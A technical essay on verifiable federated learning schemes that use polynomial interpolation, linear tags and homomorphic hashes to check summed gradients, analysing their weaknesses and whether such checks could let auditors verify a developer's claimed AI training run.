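# Polynomial-interpolation checks on outsourced computation, and whether they could verify a claimed AI training run

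## What an auditor would have to confirm, and the ideas needed to follow the argument

A training run is the long computation that turns a set of initial numbers, the weights, into a finished AI model. The developer chooses an algorithm, a body of data and an amount of computation, then runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a file of final weights. Outsiders see at most that file, and often only the product built on it, but some of them need to know how the weights were produced. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service). The developer itself reports how many operations the training took.

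Suppose a developer claims that it trained a model using a particular algorithm, dataset and amount of computation, and an auditor wants to check the claim. Hardly any auditor has the chips to repeat the run and compare the weights, and the developer would have to hand over data and code that it guards as trade secrets. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying training data and computing workloads among the field's unsolved problems, along with "proof of learning", meaning evidence that the training took place.

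Cryptographers have worked on a more general form of the problem since the 1980s. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a user's doubt about whether a given output is what a given program produces from a given input. Many of the solutions rely on polynomials, and one of the simplest comes from machine learning. *VFL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses Lagrange interpolation, a formula for recovering a polynomial from a few of its values, to let a group that trains a model together check that a remote server added up their contributions correctly. The check adds little overhead, and the overhead for each member does not grow with the size of the group. Whether a similar check could help the auditor depends on what the auditor has to confirm, which is easiest to see in a single training step.

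### One training step, and a long chain of them

At step t the model has weights wₜ. The developer draws a batch Bₜ of training examples and measures the model's error on them with a loss function L. The gradient gₜ = ∇L(wₜ, Bₜ) is a list with one number per weight; each number gives the effect of a small change in that weight on the error. The step then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

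wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · gₜ

The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of the move. For example, a toy model might have a single weight w and predict y as w·x, with a batch of one example, x = 2 and y = 6. If w = 1, the squared error (6 − 2w)² is 16 and its derivative, −4(6 − 2w), is −16. With η = 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8, and the error drops to 5.76. Large runs mostly use update rules that also carry running averages of earlier gradients from one step to the next, but each step still computes a new state from an old state and a batch.

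A run is a chain of such steps, which takes the initial weights w₀ to w₁, then to w₂, and so on to the finished model. Computing step 50,000 requires the weights that step 49,999 produced, so tampering with one step can alter everything after it.

The usual estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. *TESSERA v2* (2026) derives this figure for a layer with n weights. Running the layer forward takes 2n operations per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Carrying the error signal back to the layer's inputs takes another 2n, and computing the gradient for the layer's own weights takes 2n more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, used the same count. The estimate is serviceable but rough, because it leaves out the operations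 whose number grows with the square of the text length.

The total is therefore about 6 × weights × tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a worked example, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*: a language model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens took 7.5 × 10²² operations, which matches this formula. An auditor whose machine performs 10¹⁵ operations per second without pause would need almost two and a half years to repeat that run, and more than three centuries to repeat a run at the AI Act's threshold.

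Federated learning, which Google proposed in 2016, divides a training step between a server and several participants, each holding data it does not want to share, such as one hospital's records. All participants start the round with the same weights w. Participant i computes a gradient gᵢ on its own data and sends it to the server. The server adds up the gradients (aggregation) and returns the sum, and everybody replaces w by w − η · (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), the paper that introduced the method, scales each participant's average gradient by its share of the data. The result is then exactly the gradient on the pooled data, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The participants do most of the computation, and the server only adds. Fu and colleagues still worry that the server might skip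 part of its work to save money, or return a forged sum to influence the model.

### The vocabulary of proof systems

In cryptography, the prover is the party that did a computation and wants others to accept the result, and the verifier is the party that checks it. In federated learning, the server is the prover and each participant can act as a verifier. In an audit, the developer is the prover and the auditor is the verifier.

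A useful check needs two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover, such as a server that returns the right sum, passes. Soundness means that a false claim passes with at most a small, stated probability, such as one in a trillion. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a standard survey of the subject, defines both as probabilities over the verifier's own random choices. A soundness error of one in a trillion therefore limits the chance that any single false claim passes, however skilled the cheater, and does not estimate how often developers lie. The formal definition tolerates an error as large as one third because repeating the check shrinks it quickly. If an honest prover always passes, the verifier can require twenty passes in a row, which reduces a cheater's chance to about one in 3.5 billion. Thaler calls a protocol an argument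 if it is sound only against provers who lack the computing power to break the underlying cryptography, and this weaker guarantee is usually enough for an auditor.

A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data, so that its owner can later reveal it or prove things about it but cannot change it. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking a provider that trains a model on someone else's behalf, the provider posts a commitment to the intermediate states of the run. A random draw then selects which stretches of the run a committee will recompute. The draw has to come after the commitment because a provider that knew the result beforehand could do those stretches honestly and invent the rest. A provider can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one, so a commitment gives little assurance until someone checks the data behind it.

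A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the hidden data. In Thaler's example, a woman publishes a scrambled version of her password that nobody can unscramble, then proves that she knows the password without disclosing it. In an audit, such a proof would show that the committed weights result from running a stated algorithm on the committed data, without revealing either the weights or the data to the auditor. Any cryptographic proof that committed weights were produced this way is called a proof of training, whether or not it hides the weights or data.

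### Two facts about polynomials

The checks use arithmetic in a finite field, where no result needs rounding. The simplest kind of finite field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by p. For p = 11, 7 + 6 is 2, and 5 · 9 is 1, so dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 9.

In any field, m points with different x-values fix exactly one polynomial of degree below m. Two points fix a line; three fix a parabola, or something simpler if they happen to lie on a line. Lagrange interpolation writes the polynomial down directly. For the points (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ) it is

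P(X) = y₁ · ℓ₁(X) + … + yₘ · ℓₘ(X),

where ℓᵢ(X) is the product of the fractions (X − xⱼ)/(xᵢ − xⱼ) over every j other than i. Each ℓᵢ equals 1 at its own point xᵢ and 0 at all the others, so P has the right value everywhere it should. In an example of Thaler's with p = 11, the list 2, 1, 1, placed at X = 0, 1 and 2, becomes the polynomial 6X² + 4X + 2. At X = 2 this comes to 24 + 8 + 2 = 34, which leaves the remainder 1, as it should.

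The other fact is that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, the points where it equals zero. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree at no more than d points, because their difference has a root wherever they agree. (This is also why only one polynomial fits the m points above.) If the last entry of Thaler's list is changed so that the list reads 2, 1, 0, the polynomial becomes 2 − X. The difference between the old polynomial and the new one is 6X² + 5X, which modulo 11 is zero only at X = 0 and X = 1, so the two polynomials differ at the other nine of the eleven points. Comparing them at one random point would reveal the change nine times in eleven, while comparing one random entry of the lists would reveal it only a third of the time.

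Realistic fields are much bigger. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, a prime of about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, the polynomials for two different million-entry lists agree at a random point with probability below one in two trillion. The point must be random, and the prover must not learn it in time to use it. A prover who knew that the comparison would take place at X = 1 could submit the false list 2, 1, 0 and pass the check.

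Thaler's first example of a proof system applies this idea to matrix multiplication, which makes up nearly all of the computation in training. A prover supplies an n × n table C and claims that it is the product of A and B. Following a method that Freivalds published in 1977, the verifier picks a random r, forms the column x = (1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹), and compares C·x with A·(B·x). If some row of C is wrong, the two results for that row are the values at r of two different polynomials of degree at most n − 1, so they are equal with probability at most (n − 1)/p. For n = 10,000, the schoolbook product takes 10¹² multiplications and the check about 3 × 10⁸. This ratio is encouraging for an auditor, but the verifier has to hold all three tables in exact numbers, and the check covers only one of the enormous number of matrix multiplications in a run.

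### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When someone reports that a piece of training "checks out", the statement may mean any of these:

1. The server added the gradients correctly.
2. The developer computed one step correctly.
3. The developer performed the whole run as described.
4. The developer performed nothing beyond the declared run.

An honest server will correctly add whatever gradients the participants send, even made-up ones. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2026 survey of verifiable federated learning, therefore treat correct aggregation and correct local training as separate claims. They point out that a participant can always submit numbers that satisfy formal limits, on size for example, without having trained anything. Of the thirteen systems they examine, ten address aggregation and six address local training. The difference in computation explains much of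 this gap. The work of adding grows with the number of participants times the number of weights, while the work of training grows with the number of weights times the amount of data times the number of passes over it. Fu and colleagues' interpolation check covers only the sum, and their scheme assumes that participants send correct gradients.

For a single step, the claim is that applying the update formula to wₜ and the batch Bₜ gives wₜ₊₁. A developer could demonstrate this for a step that starts from stolen weights, or from weights it had trained on undisclosed data. To confirm the whole run, the auditor must therefore establish that it began from the stated initial weights, that every step was computed correctly from the output of the one before, that every batch was drawn from the declared data in the declared way, and that the final weights are those of the model in question. *Verifying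 International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats establishing that a developer "actually did the claimed development or deployment" as a separate goal from checking that the declared model meets the rules, since an honest declaration can describe a forbidden run.

An auditor would also have to confirm that nothing else took place, which no mathematical check of the declared run can establish. Suppose a developer proves beyond doubt that it carried out its declared run of 7.5 × 10²² operations. The proof would remain valid if the same chips trained a second, larger model the following month, because the second run leaves no trace in the first. Erben and colleagues therefore discuss checks on declared amounts of computation separately from the search for undeclared runs. Baker and colleagues divide that search into one for undeclared uses of known chips and one for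 undeclared chips.

For known chips, the proposed remedy is compute accounting, which checks that declared activities explain all the use of a set of chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sketches how a developer might use it to show that it has trained no model above some threshold. The developer submits every workload in its data centres to verification and shows that the workloads' operations add up to the centres' full capacity. This accounting does not cover secret data centres, which intelligence services and whistleblowers would have to find. Baker and colleagues reckon that a verification regime catches a violation about as often as its weakest part does, since a violator who can choose where to cheat will choose that part. So if proofs of training made false declarations impossible, a determined developer would leave the forbidden run undeclared.

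## How the interpolation check on summed gradients works

Fu and colleagues designed VFL for a server that may return a false sum and may also try to reconstruct training data from the gradients it receives. The scheme therefore has to hide individual gradients as well as check the total. It uses the same polynomials for both, which makes the protocol more complicated than a check alone.

### One round, step by step

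A trusted key generator acts once, before training starts. It chooses the model's initial weights and two lists of m secret numbers each, a₁ to aₘ and b₁ to bₘ, where m is at least 3 and no number is on both lists. It gives both lists to every participant but not to the server. Participant i also gets a check value Aᵢ, which, like a gradient, contains one number for each weight of the model. Everybody gets the total A = A₁ + … + Aₙ. Each pair of participants shares two secret seeds. A seed is a short number from which a program can produce a long stream of random-looking numbers, and anyone with the same seed can produce the same stream. The steps below happen separately for each weight.

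At the start of a round, participant i computes a gradient gᵢ from its own data. To mask the gradient, it takes one number from each of the two streams it shares with each other participant, subtracts one and adds the other, while the partner does the reverse. If the two numbers are 50 and 8, one partner's gradient changes by −50 + 8 and the other's by +50 − 8. Each masked gradient looks like noise, but the masks cancel when the server adds the gradients. Every round uses unused numbers from the streams. Fu and colleagues prove that the masks still protect the remaining participants when up to n − 2 of the n participants collude with the server, since any two honest participants share masks that nobody else can compute.

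Next, the participant splits its masked gradient into m − 1 random shares that add up to it. It finds the polynomial Fᵢ of degree below m that equals these shares at a₁ to aₘ₋₁ and the check value Aᵢ at aₘ. It then evaluates Fᵢ at b₁ to bₘ to get the m numbers it will send.

The participant uses the Chinese remainder theorem to pack its m numbers into one before sending them. If no two divisors share a factor greater than 1, any list of remainders, one for each divisor, corresponds to exactly one whole number below the product of the divisors. With divisors 5 and 7, the list (2, 3) becomes 17 and the list (1, 2) becomes 16. Adding 17 and 16 gives 33, whose remainders are 3 and 5, the sums of the corresponding entries. The server can therefore add packed numbers without unpacking them, provided each divisor is larger than any sum that can occur. The server knows the divisors, so packing does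 not hide the original numbers from it.

The server adds the packed numbers and returns the total. Each participant unpacks it into m values, which should be F(b₁) to F(bₘ), where F = F₁ + … + Fₙ. A sum of polynomials of degree below m also has degree below m, so these m values determine F. The participant computes F(aₘ) and compares it with A. If they differ, it rejects the result and training stops. Otherwise, it computes F(a₁) + … + F(aₘ₋₁). This is the total of everybody's shares and therefore the sum of the masked gradients, which equals the sum of the real gradients. The participant divides this sum by n and updates its copy of the model.

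### A round with two participants

As a small example without masks or packing, let m = 3, a = (1, 2, 3) and b = (4, 5, 6), and suppose the model has a single weight. Participant 1 splits its gradient of 10 into 4 + 6 and has check value 5. Participant 2 splits its gradient of 20 into 7 + 13 and has check value 1. Participant 1's polynomial is −1.5X² + 6.5X − 1, which equals 4, 6 and 5 at X = 1, 2 and 3.

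| | X = 1 (share) | X = 2 (share) | X = 3 (check) | X = 4 (sent) | X = 5 (sent) | X = 6 (sent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | −6 | −16 |
| Participant 2 | 7 | 13 | 1 | −29 | −77 | −143 |
| Sum | 11 | 19 | 6 | −28 | −83 | −159 |

The server receives only the three columns on the right and returns −28, −83 and −159. Each participant interpolates through (4, −28), (5, −83) and (6, −159) and finds F(3) = 6, which matches A = 5 + 1. It then computes F(1) + F(2) = 11 + 19 = 30, the sum of the two gradients.

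A lazy server might leave out participant 2 and return 1, −6 and −16. Interpolation would then give F(3) = 5 instead of 6, and both participants would reject the result. The same thing happens if participant 2 loses its connection, so VFL cannot finish a round without every participant.

### Which errors pass the test

Lagrange's formula turns the test into a weighted sum of the numbers that the server returns. In the example,

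F(3) = 3 · F(4) − 3 · F(5) + 1 · F(6).

The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend only on the points, so they are the same for every weight in the model. If the server adds errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ to the three correct sums, the false result passes exactly when 3e₁ − 3e₂ + e₃ = 0. Adding 1 to only the first sum changes F(3) from 6 to 9, which participants notice. But adding 1 to both of the first two sums leaves F(3) at 6, so participants accept a gradient sum of 23 instead of 30. A server that knew the points could compute the multipliers and forge any result it liked, so the check depends on keeping the points secret from the server.

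Counting roots limits the chance that a server passes off a false result without knowing aₘ. Let E be the polynomial of degree below m through the server's errors, so that E(bⱼ) = eⱼ. The participant in effect reconstructs F + E, and the test passes only if E(aₘ) = 0. If at least one error is nonzero, E has at most m − 1 roots. If aₘ is equally likely to be any of the q − m field elements not on the list b, the false result passes with probability at most (m − 1)/(q − m), or roughly (m − 1)/q. In the example, the errors 1, 1 and 0 give a polynomial with roots at 3 and 6. The root at 6 doesn't help the server, because it comes from the sum the server left unchanged, so 6 is on the list b and aₘ cannot equal it. Changing only one of the m sums therefore never works, since the unchanged sums account for all m − 1 roots.

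With m = 4 and q around 2⁶⁴, the size that Fu and colleagues suggest, the root-counting bound is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, or one in six quintillion, which is still ample protection. This bound is the right measure of soundness because a cheating server only has to satisfy one linear equation, and completely random errors do that about once in q attempts. Fu and colleagues' Theorem 4 instead uses the chance of guessing all m + 1 secret points, which is below 10⁻⁹⁴ for the same m and q, and concludes that forgery is impossible. However, a server can forge a result without guessing those points. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) also depends on a hidden linear test, and under its security analysis a cheating server can likewise do no better than random guessing.

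### A check value that never changes

The bound assumes that the server has learned nothing about aₘ. This is reasonable in the first round, because random shares make each upload look like noise. It fails in the second round because the key generator in VFL hands out the check values and points only once, at set-up, and participants reuse them in every round. Fu and colleagues do not discuss this consequence, but the example shows it.

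Suppose that in the next round participant 1 has gradient 8, split into 3 + 5, and participant 2 has gradient 16, split into 9 + 7, with the same check values as before. They send (3, −1, −7) and (−9, −23, −41). The correct sums are −6, −24 and −48, which give F(3) = 6 and a gradient sum of 24. If the server instead returns the first round's −28, −83 and −159, F(3) is again 6, so the test passes and both participants apply the old sum of 30. A participant that had kept the earlier result would spot an exact copy, but not the average of the two rounds, which also gives F(3) = 6 and a gradient sum of 27. Passing the test therefore shows that a result combines sums of this group's gradients, but not whether it is this round's sum, an earlier one or a mixture.

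The server can also work out the secret multipliers. Between the two rounds, participant 1's upload changed by (2, 5, 9) and participant 2's by (20, 54, 102). The check values stayed the same, so the weighted sum of each change must be zero. If the multipliers are x, y and z, then 2x + 5y + 9z = 0 and 20x + 54y + 102z = 0. The server also knows that x + y + z = 1, because Lagrange multipliers always add up to 1. The only solution is 3, −3 and 1. The server can then forge any sum and pass the test every time. With m = 4 it needs three independent changes instead of two, but the multipliers are the same for every weight, so with a million-weight model the server gets a million changes per participant after two rounds. Masking doesn't prevent this, because participants mask their gradients and not their check values.

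New check values for each round would stop both attacks. Participants could derive them from a common seed and the round number, for example. Later work treats tying evidence to a specific round as a basic requirement. Rizzini and colleagues want every piece of evidence to include a round identifier so that a verifier can detect a replay, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has participants sign the session and round number along with their inputs. VerifyNet, one of the first schemes for checking a server's sum, has a weakness similar to VFL's. *Enhanced Security Verifiable Secure Aggregation Scheme in Federated Learning* reports successful attacks on it in which a malicious server builds a forgery from past rounds' data.

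### What the check costs

Fu and colleagues tested VFL on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Twenty participants, simulated on a desktop computer, trained a network with 1,192,202 weights, using a rented cloud machine as the server. After 400 rounds the model classified about 94% of images correctly, against about 95% for federated learning without the scheme. In exact arithmetic there should be no difference, since participants recover the exact sum. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2023), who based a later scheme called *VCD-FL* on VFL, attribute the loss to rounding, because VFL must first convert gradients to whole numbers.

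The test took each participant 0.325 seconds per round with m = 4 and 0.623 seconds with m = 8. A rival scheme by Ma and colleagues took 14.624 seconds, and its time rises with the number of participants because all of them must take part in verification. VFL's time stays constant because a participant does m multiplications for each weight, however many others contribute to the sum. Preparing an upload took longer than checking the result, at 1.383 seconds with m = 4 and 4.916 seconds with m = 8. Recovering the sum took another 0.961 and 4.379 seconds. A full round took about 3 seconds with m = 4, against 45.5 for the rival scheme.

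The server took 0.026 seconds to compute the sum. Each participant spent about twelve times as long checking it, though the comparison is rough because the machines differed. VFL still makes sense because it reduces traffic. Participants could exchange masked gradients directly and add them up themselves, but each would then have to download nineteen lists of numbers instead of one. An auditor of a training run, by contrast, needs to save computation. Training takes an enormous amount of it, so a check that takes even more would be useless.

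VFL's traffic figures are less convincing. Fu and colleagues report 18.20 MB per participant per round for any value of m, the same as for ordinary federated learning, reasoning that packing turns m numbers back into one. But the packed number must be as long as the m numbers together to hold them all. The 18.20 MB allows 64 bits per weight, so with m = 4 each packed value would have only 16 bits on average. The field could then have no more than about 65,000 elements, and the bound on the probability of a successful forgery would rise to about one in 22,000. With m = 8, each value would have 8 bits and the bound would be roughly one in 37. Participants therefore can't have both the small messages and the strong guarantee. Gao and colleagues make the same objection about length, and Qin, Yang and Tang (2026), in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, list heavy communication and vulnerability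 to dropouts as the scheme's weaknesses.

### VCD-FL: fewer polynomials, and a defence against collusion

Gao and colleagues' main criticism of VFL is that its test fails if even one participant colludes with the server. VFL protects gradients against such collusion, but all participants hold the same lists of secret points. If one participant passes these lists to the server, the server can forge sums that all the others will accept.

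VCD-FL also needs fewer polynomials. VFL splits each gradient entry into m − 1 shares and uses one polynomial per entry, while VCD-FL leaves the entries whole and runs one polynomial through a group of m − 1 entries plus a check value. In the example above, 4 and 6 would be two separate gradient entries instead of shares of one, and the same polynomial would pass through both. Participants send the polynomial's coefficients, here −1.5, 6.5 and −1, instead of its values at a second list of secret points. They can also compress the gradient by sending only its largest entries and letting the others accumulate until they are large enough to send.

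VCD-FL adds another test to guard against collusion. Before uploading anything, each participant multiplies every group of entries by a matrix U, known to all participants, and publishes the result as a commitment. After the server returns its sum, the participants together draw a random vector R, multiply the sum by U and then by R, and compare the result with the value computed from the commitments. This resembles Freivalds' check for matrix products. Nobody can predict R as long as one participant is honest, so Gao and colleagues conclude that a forged sum will almost certainly fail even if the server colludes with all the other participants. They also use the two tests for diagnosis. If a sum fails both, the server probably just skipped work, but if it passes the interpolation test and fails the commitment test, that points to collusion.

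The conclusion is too strong, because U is singular, so it sends some nonzero vectors to zero. Gao and colleagues chose a singular U so that nobody could work backwards from a commitment to a gradient. But if the server adds one of those vectors to the sum, multiplying by U removes the change, and no choice of R will reveal it. For example, if U has rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the two participants' entries are (4, 6) and (7, 13), the correct sum is (11, 19). U turns both this and the false sum (12, 18) into (30, 60). A server that has learned U and the secret points from one dishonest participant can return the polynomial through 12, 18 and the correct check value 6, and it will pass both tests. An invertible U would prevent this, but then anybody who knew U could compute every participant's gradient from its commitment. With a singular U, the more of each gradient the commitments hide, the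 more errors they let through.

VCD-FL handles dropouts with secret sharing, which divides a secret among several people so that any large enough group of them can restore it. Each participant's check values come from a seed, and the other participants hold shares of that seed. If a participant drops out before releasing its check values, the others can reconstruct them and finish the test. This only helps after everyone has uploaded, because the server waits for every upload before adding any of them, and if one participant never uploads, its partners' masks do not cancel.

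Gao and colleagues compared the two schemes on MNIST, using a laptop and smaller networks. With 101,770 weights, VCD-FL reached 90.92% accuracy after 300 iterations and VFL reached 88.90%. With a convolutional network, a type designed for images, accuracy after 500 iterations was 94.83% for VCD-FL and 93.38% for VFL. Preparing an upload of 100,000 weights took 20.4 seconds with VCD-FL and 96.9 with VFL, and keeping only a quarter of the entries reduced VCD-FL's time to 9.0 seconds. Recovering and checking the sum took 1.6 seconds instead of 8.7.

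The speed-up is doubtful. Fu and colleagues' implementation prepared nearly twelve times as many weights in 1.4 seconds, making it about 800 times faster per weight than the version of VFL that Gao and colleagues used for comparison. The likely reason is that Gao and colleagues count the work of constructing the Lagrange polynomials again for every weight. VFL uses the same points for all weights, so a participant can construct the polynomials once and reuse them. Gao and colleagues' traffic measurements also disagree with their own formulas. For the larger network, they measured uploads of 2.405 MB for VCD-FL and 2.975 MB for VFL, but the formulas give about 0.49 MB and at most 2.4 MB, respectively.

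### CVFL: a chain of users

*CVFL* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) changed who adds the gradients by having the users pass a running total along a chain. A trusted agency sends a random mask to the first user, who adds their gradient and passes the total on. Each later user does the same, and the last sends the masked total to the agency. The agency splits this total into m − 1 shares, interpolates a polynomial through them and a random number from the user who is checking, and gives the polynomial to the server. The server evaluates it at the points a₁ to aₘ and returns the value at aₘ, which the user compares with their random number.

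That number is new in every round, so an old answer no longer passes. But the agency also sends the list of points to the server, so no point is secret. The server can therefore evaluate the polynomial correctly at aₘ, pass the user's check, and still put a different sum into the model. Wang and colleagues add a further comparison, in which the user predicts the final aggregate by another interpolation, but one input to this prediction is an aggregate the server computed. The agency must also take part in every round, whereas VFL's key generator can withdraw after set-up.

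With 100 users and ten passes over MNIST, CVFL reached 90.63% accuracy with a simple network and 96.72% with a convolutional one, close to ordinary federated learning. When users' data differed in kind, accuracy was 87.47% and 93.53%. Wang and colleagues report that CVFL took less total time than VFL with five and ten users. But for 20 iterations, its running time grew almost in proportion to the number of users, from 110 seconds with 10 users to 852 seconds with 80. These totals include training, so they do not show how long the check takes.

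Wang and colleagues assume that users do not collude with the server. A user's two neighbours in the chain can still collude to obtain that user's exact gradient, by subtracting the total the user received from the total it passed on. The scheme also makes no provision for dropouts, so a single user going offline mid-round breaks the chain.

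## What the check depends on, and what it leaves unproved

VFL's test is a weighted sum of the server's totals. It works because adding the uploads and then taking the weighted sum gives the same result as taking the weighted sum of each upload and then adding the results. This is because a weighted sum is a linear function, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and that multiplying x by a number multiplies f(x) by the same number. The test depends on this linearity, and Lagrange interpolation is only one way to choose the weights.

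### The same test without polynomials

*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* uses random multipliers instead. The participants share a secret key vector k with one number for each model weight. Each participant computes a tag by multiplying every entry of its gradient (or its updated weights) by the matching entry of k and adding up the products, modulo a prime. The tags add up as the gradients do, so the tag of the correct sum must equal the sum of the tags.

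Suppose the model has two weights, the key is k = (3, 5), and the prime is 101. A participant with gradient (4, 6) gets the tag 3×4 + 5×6 = 42, and one with gradient (7, 13) gets 21 + 65 = 86. The tags add up to 128, which leaves the remainder 27 when divided by 101. The correct sum (11, 19) also gives 33 + 95 = 128, so it passes. The false sum (12, 18), which passed both of VCD-FL's tests, gives 126 and fails. The false sum (16, 16) would pass, but to find it the server would have to know the ratio between the two key numbers. If the server doesn't know it, any given error smaller than 101 passes with probability at most one in 100, and a realistic prime makes that chance negligible. The prime must be at least as large as the range of the gradient entries, because adding 101 to an entry leaves the tag unchanged.

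Two servers run the scheme, one adding the masked gradients and the other adding the masked tags. Each supplies half of the key from which participants derive k, so neither can work out k alone. Participants derive a new k in every round, which prevents the replays that defeat VFL. The tag is a single number however large the model is, whereas VFL needs a check value for every weight. With 20,000 weights, a participant took 9.5 milliseconds to check the sum. The scheme needs a second server, which must not collude with the first. As in VFL, a single participant who passes the secret to a server defeats the check.

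Homomorphic hashes let everybody use the multipliers without being able to read them. *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"* (Guo, 2022) defines such a hash by two properties: the hashes of two vectors combine into the hash of their sum, and nobody can feasibly find two different vectors with the same hash. In a toy version, the hash of (x₁, x₂) is 2 to the power x₁ times 3 to the power x₂, modulo 23. The gradients (4, 6) and (7, 13) then have hashes 3 and 2. Their product is 6, which is also the hash of the true sum, (11, 19), while the false sum (12, 18) has hash 4. A forger would need to know which power of 2 equals 3. Modulo 23, trial and error quickly gives the answer, 8, but nobody knows a practical way to find it in the much larger groups that cryptographers use.

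This security requires more computation, because each weight now needs an exponentiation instead of a multiplication. In *VerifyNet* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020), the server uses such hashes to build a proof of the sum, which it sends to every user. *VeriFL* (Guo, Liu and colleagues) reduced the traffic by having each participant commit to the short hash of its gradient instead of the gradient itself. But the hash of a given vector is always the same, so if a participant's vector has only a few possible values, an attacker can hash them all and see which one matches. Guo's repaired version hashes the masked vectors.

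*EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) makes the multipliers public but chooses them only after the server returns a masked sum. The participants derive the key vector from a hash of that sum. The server can compute the vector too, but if it changes the sum, the vector also changes.

### Five conditions for the analogy

The case for using such a check in an audit is an argument by analogy. Participants who cannot see inside a server can still catch it misreporting a sum, so an auditor who cannot see inside a developer's data centre should be able to catch it misreporting a training run. For this to follow, five features of the sum have to carry over to training:

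1. The function is linear. Training is not: in the one-weight model from the first section, doubling both x and y makes the gradient four times as large.
2. The checkers supply the inputs themselves and have good reason to trust them. In an audit, the developer supplies all the inputs.
3. The arithmetic is exact, so everybody who adds the same numbers gets the same result. Training chips round their results, and two honest computations of one step can differ slightly.
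4. The rule leaves the prover no free choices, so only one answer is right for given inputs. A developer chooses the initial weights and the order of the data, so many different runs can fit one description.
5. The computation is so small that checking it may cost more than doing it. VFL's check took longer than the sum itself, which nobody could afford for a large training run.

Training as developers normally do it meets none of these conditions. Better engineering could help with some of them. For example, a developer could set its random choices in advance or control how its chips round numbers. The second condition instead depends on who holds the data and does the computing.

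### The suspect supplies the inputs

Fu and colleagues assume that participants "will upload the correct gradient values" and suspect only the server. This is reasonable in their setting, since a hospital that computed its own gradient knows where that gradient came from. In their 2022 survey, *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning*, Zhang and Yu found that schemes for checking the server commonly assume truthful participants, and that schemes for checking participants commonly assume a server that follows the rules. Liao and colleagues exclude participants who deliberately send wrong inputs, and Guo lists such inputs among the attacks that even the repaired VeriFL cannot prevent.

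In an audit, the developer does nearly everything that VFL divides between two sides:

| | VFL | Audit of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the training data | Participants | Developer |
| Computes the gradients | Participants | Developer |
| Adds them up | Server | Developer |
| Keeps a secret from the suspect | Participants | Nobody |
| Checks the result | Participants | Auditor |

The auditor could draw a secret key vector, but either the developer or the auditor would then have to compute the tags. A developer who knows the key can forge a tag for any sum. If the auditor computes the tags instead, the developer has to hand over every gradient, and the auditor could add them up with no more effort than tagging them takes. A homomorphic hash avoids this problem because the developer can compute hashes without learning how to forge a sum. The auditor could collect the hash of every gradient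 and check that they combine to give the hash of the declared sum, but would still have to trust the developer about where the gradients came from.

Suppose a developer has stolen a finished model and wants to present it as the product of its own training. In the one-weight model, the stolen weight is w = 3, which fits the example x = 2, y = 6. The developer claims a run of four steps starting from w = 1, with η = 0.05 and two participants, both of which it controls. Each step has to raise w by 0.5, so the two gradients must add up to −20, since −0.05 × (−20)/2 = 0.5. The developer invents gradients of −7 and −13 for one step, −12 and −8 for the next, and so on. A server adds each pair correctly, so all four interpolation checks pass. The weight rises from 1 to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, although nobody has used a training example or computed a loss.

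The same trick works for a model of any size, because the developer can treat each weight separately. VFL cannot detect the trick, because VFL's check values contain no information about the gradients. Even a full record of the run may not prove how the weights were produced. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be impossible to know that a given training transcript is the only feasible one that leads to the weights.

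A verifier that doesn't trust the inputs has to check how each gradient was computed, which means checking the training itself. *OPFL* (Su, Yao et al., 2026) does this for federated learning. Participants commit to their data before training, and to each gradient before they know which ones the verifiers will audit. A committee then recomputes a random sample of gradients using secure multi-party computation, which lets several computers calculate jointly on data that none of them can see. The committee accepts a gradient if its difference from the recomputed one is within limits measured beforehand on honest runs.

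In tests that assumed the committee audits every step, none of the attacks that Su and colleagues tried got through, including one designed with full knowledge of the limits. At a 1% audit rate, a participant that fakes a single gradient has a 99% chance of escaping detection, although it loses a deposit if caught. For a small image network with five participants, auditing 1% of steps made verification and aggregation about 99 times faster than a system that does all the training by multi-party computation. A passed audit shows that the gradient fits the committed data, but a participant that trains faithfully on poisoned data also passes.

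### How far verified training has come

Rizzini and colleagues divide what a federated learning system might prove into seven claims. Four are about the participants:

- The data match an earlier commitment.
- The update results from running the declared training rule on that data.
- The update stays within stated limits.
- The evidence belongs to the current round.

The other three claims are that the server admitted the right updates, combined them correctly and showed everybody the same result. Only the claim about the training rule connects an update to both the previous weights and the data. Even that claim doesn't establish which data the participant used, unless the participant also proves that the data match the earlier commitment.

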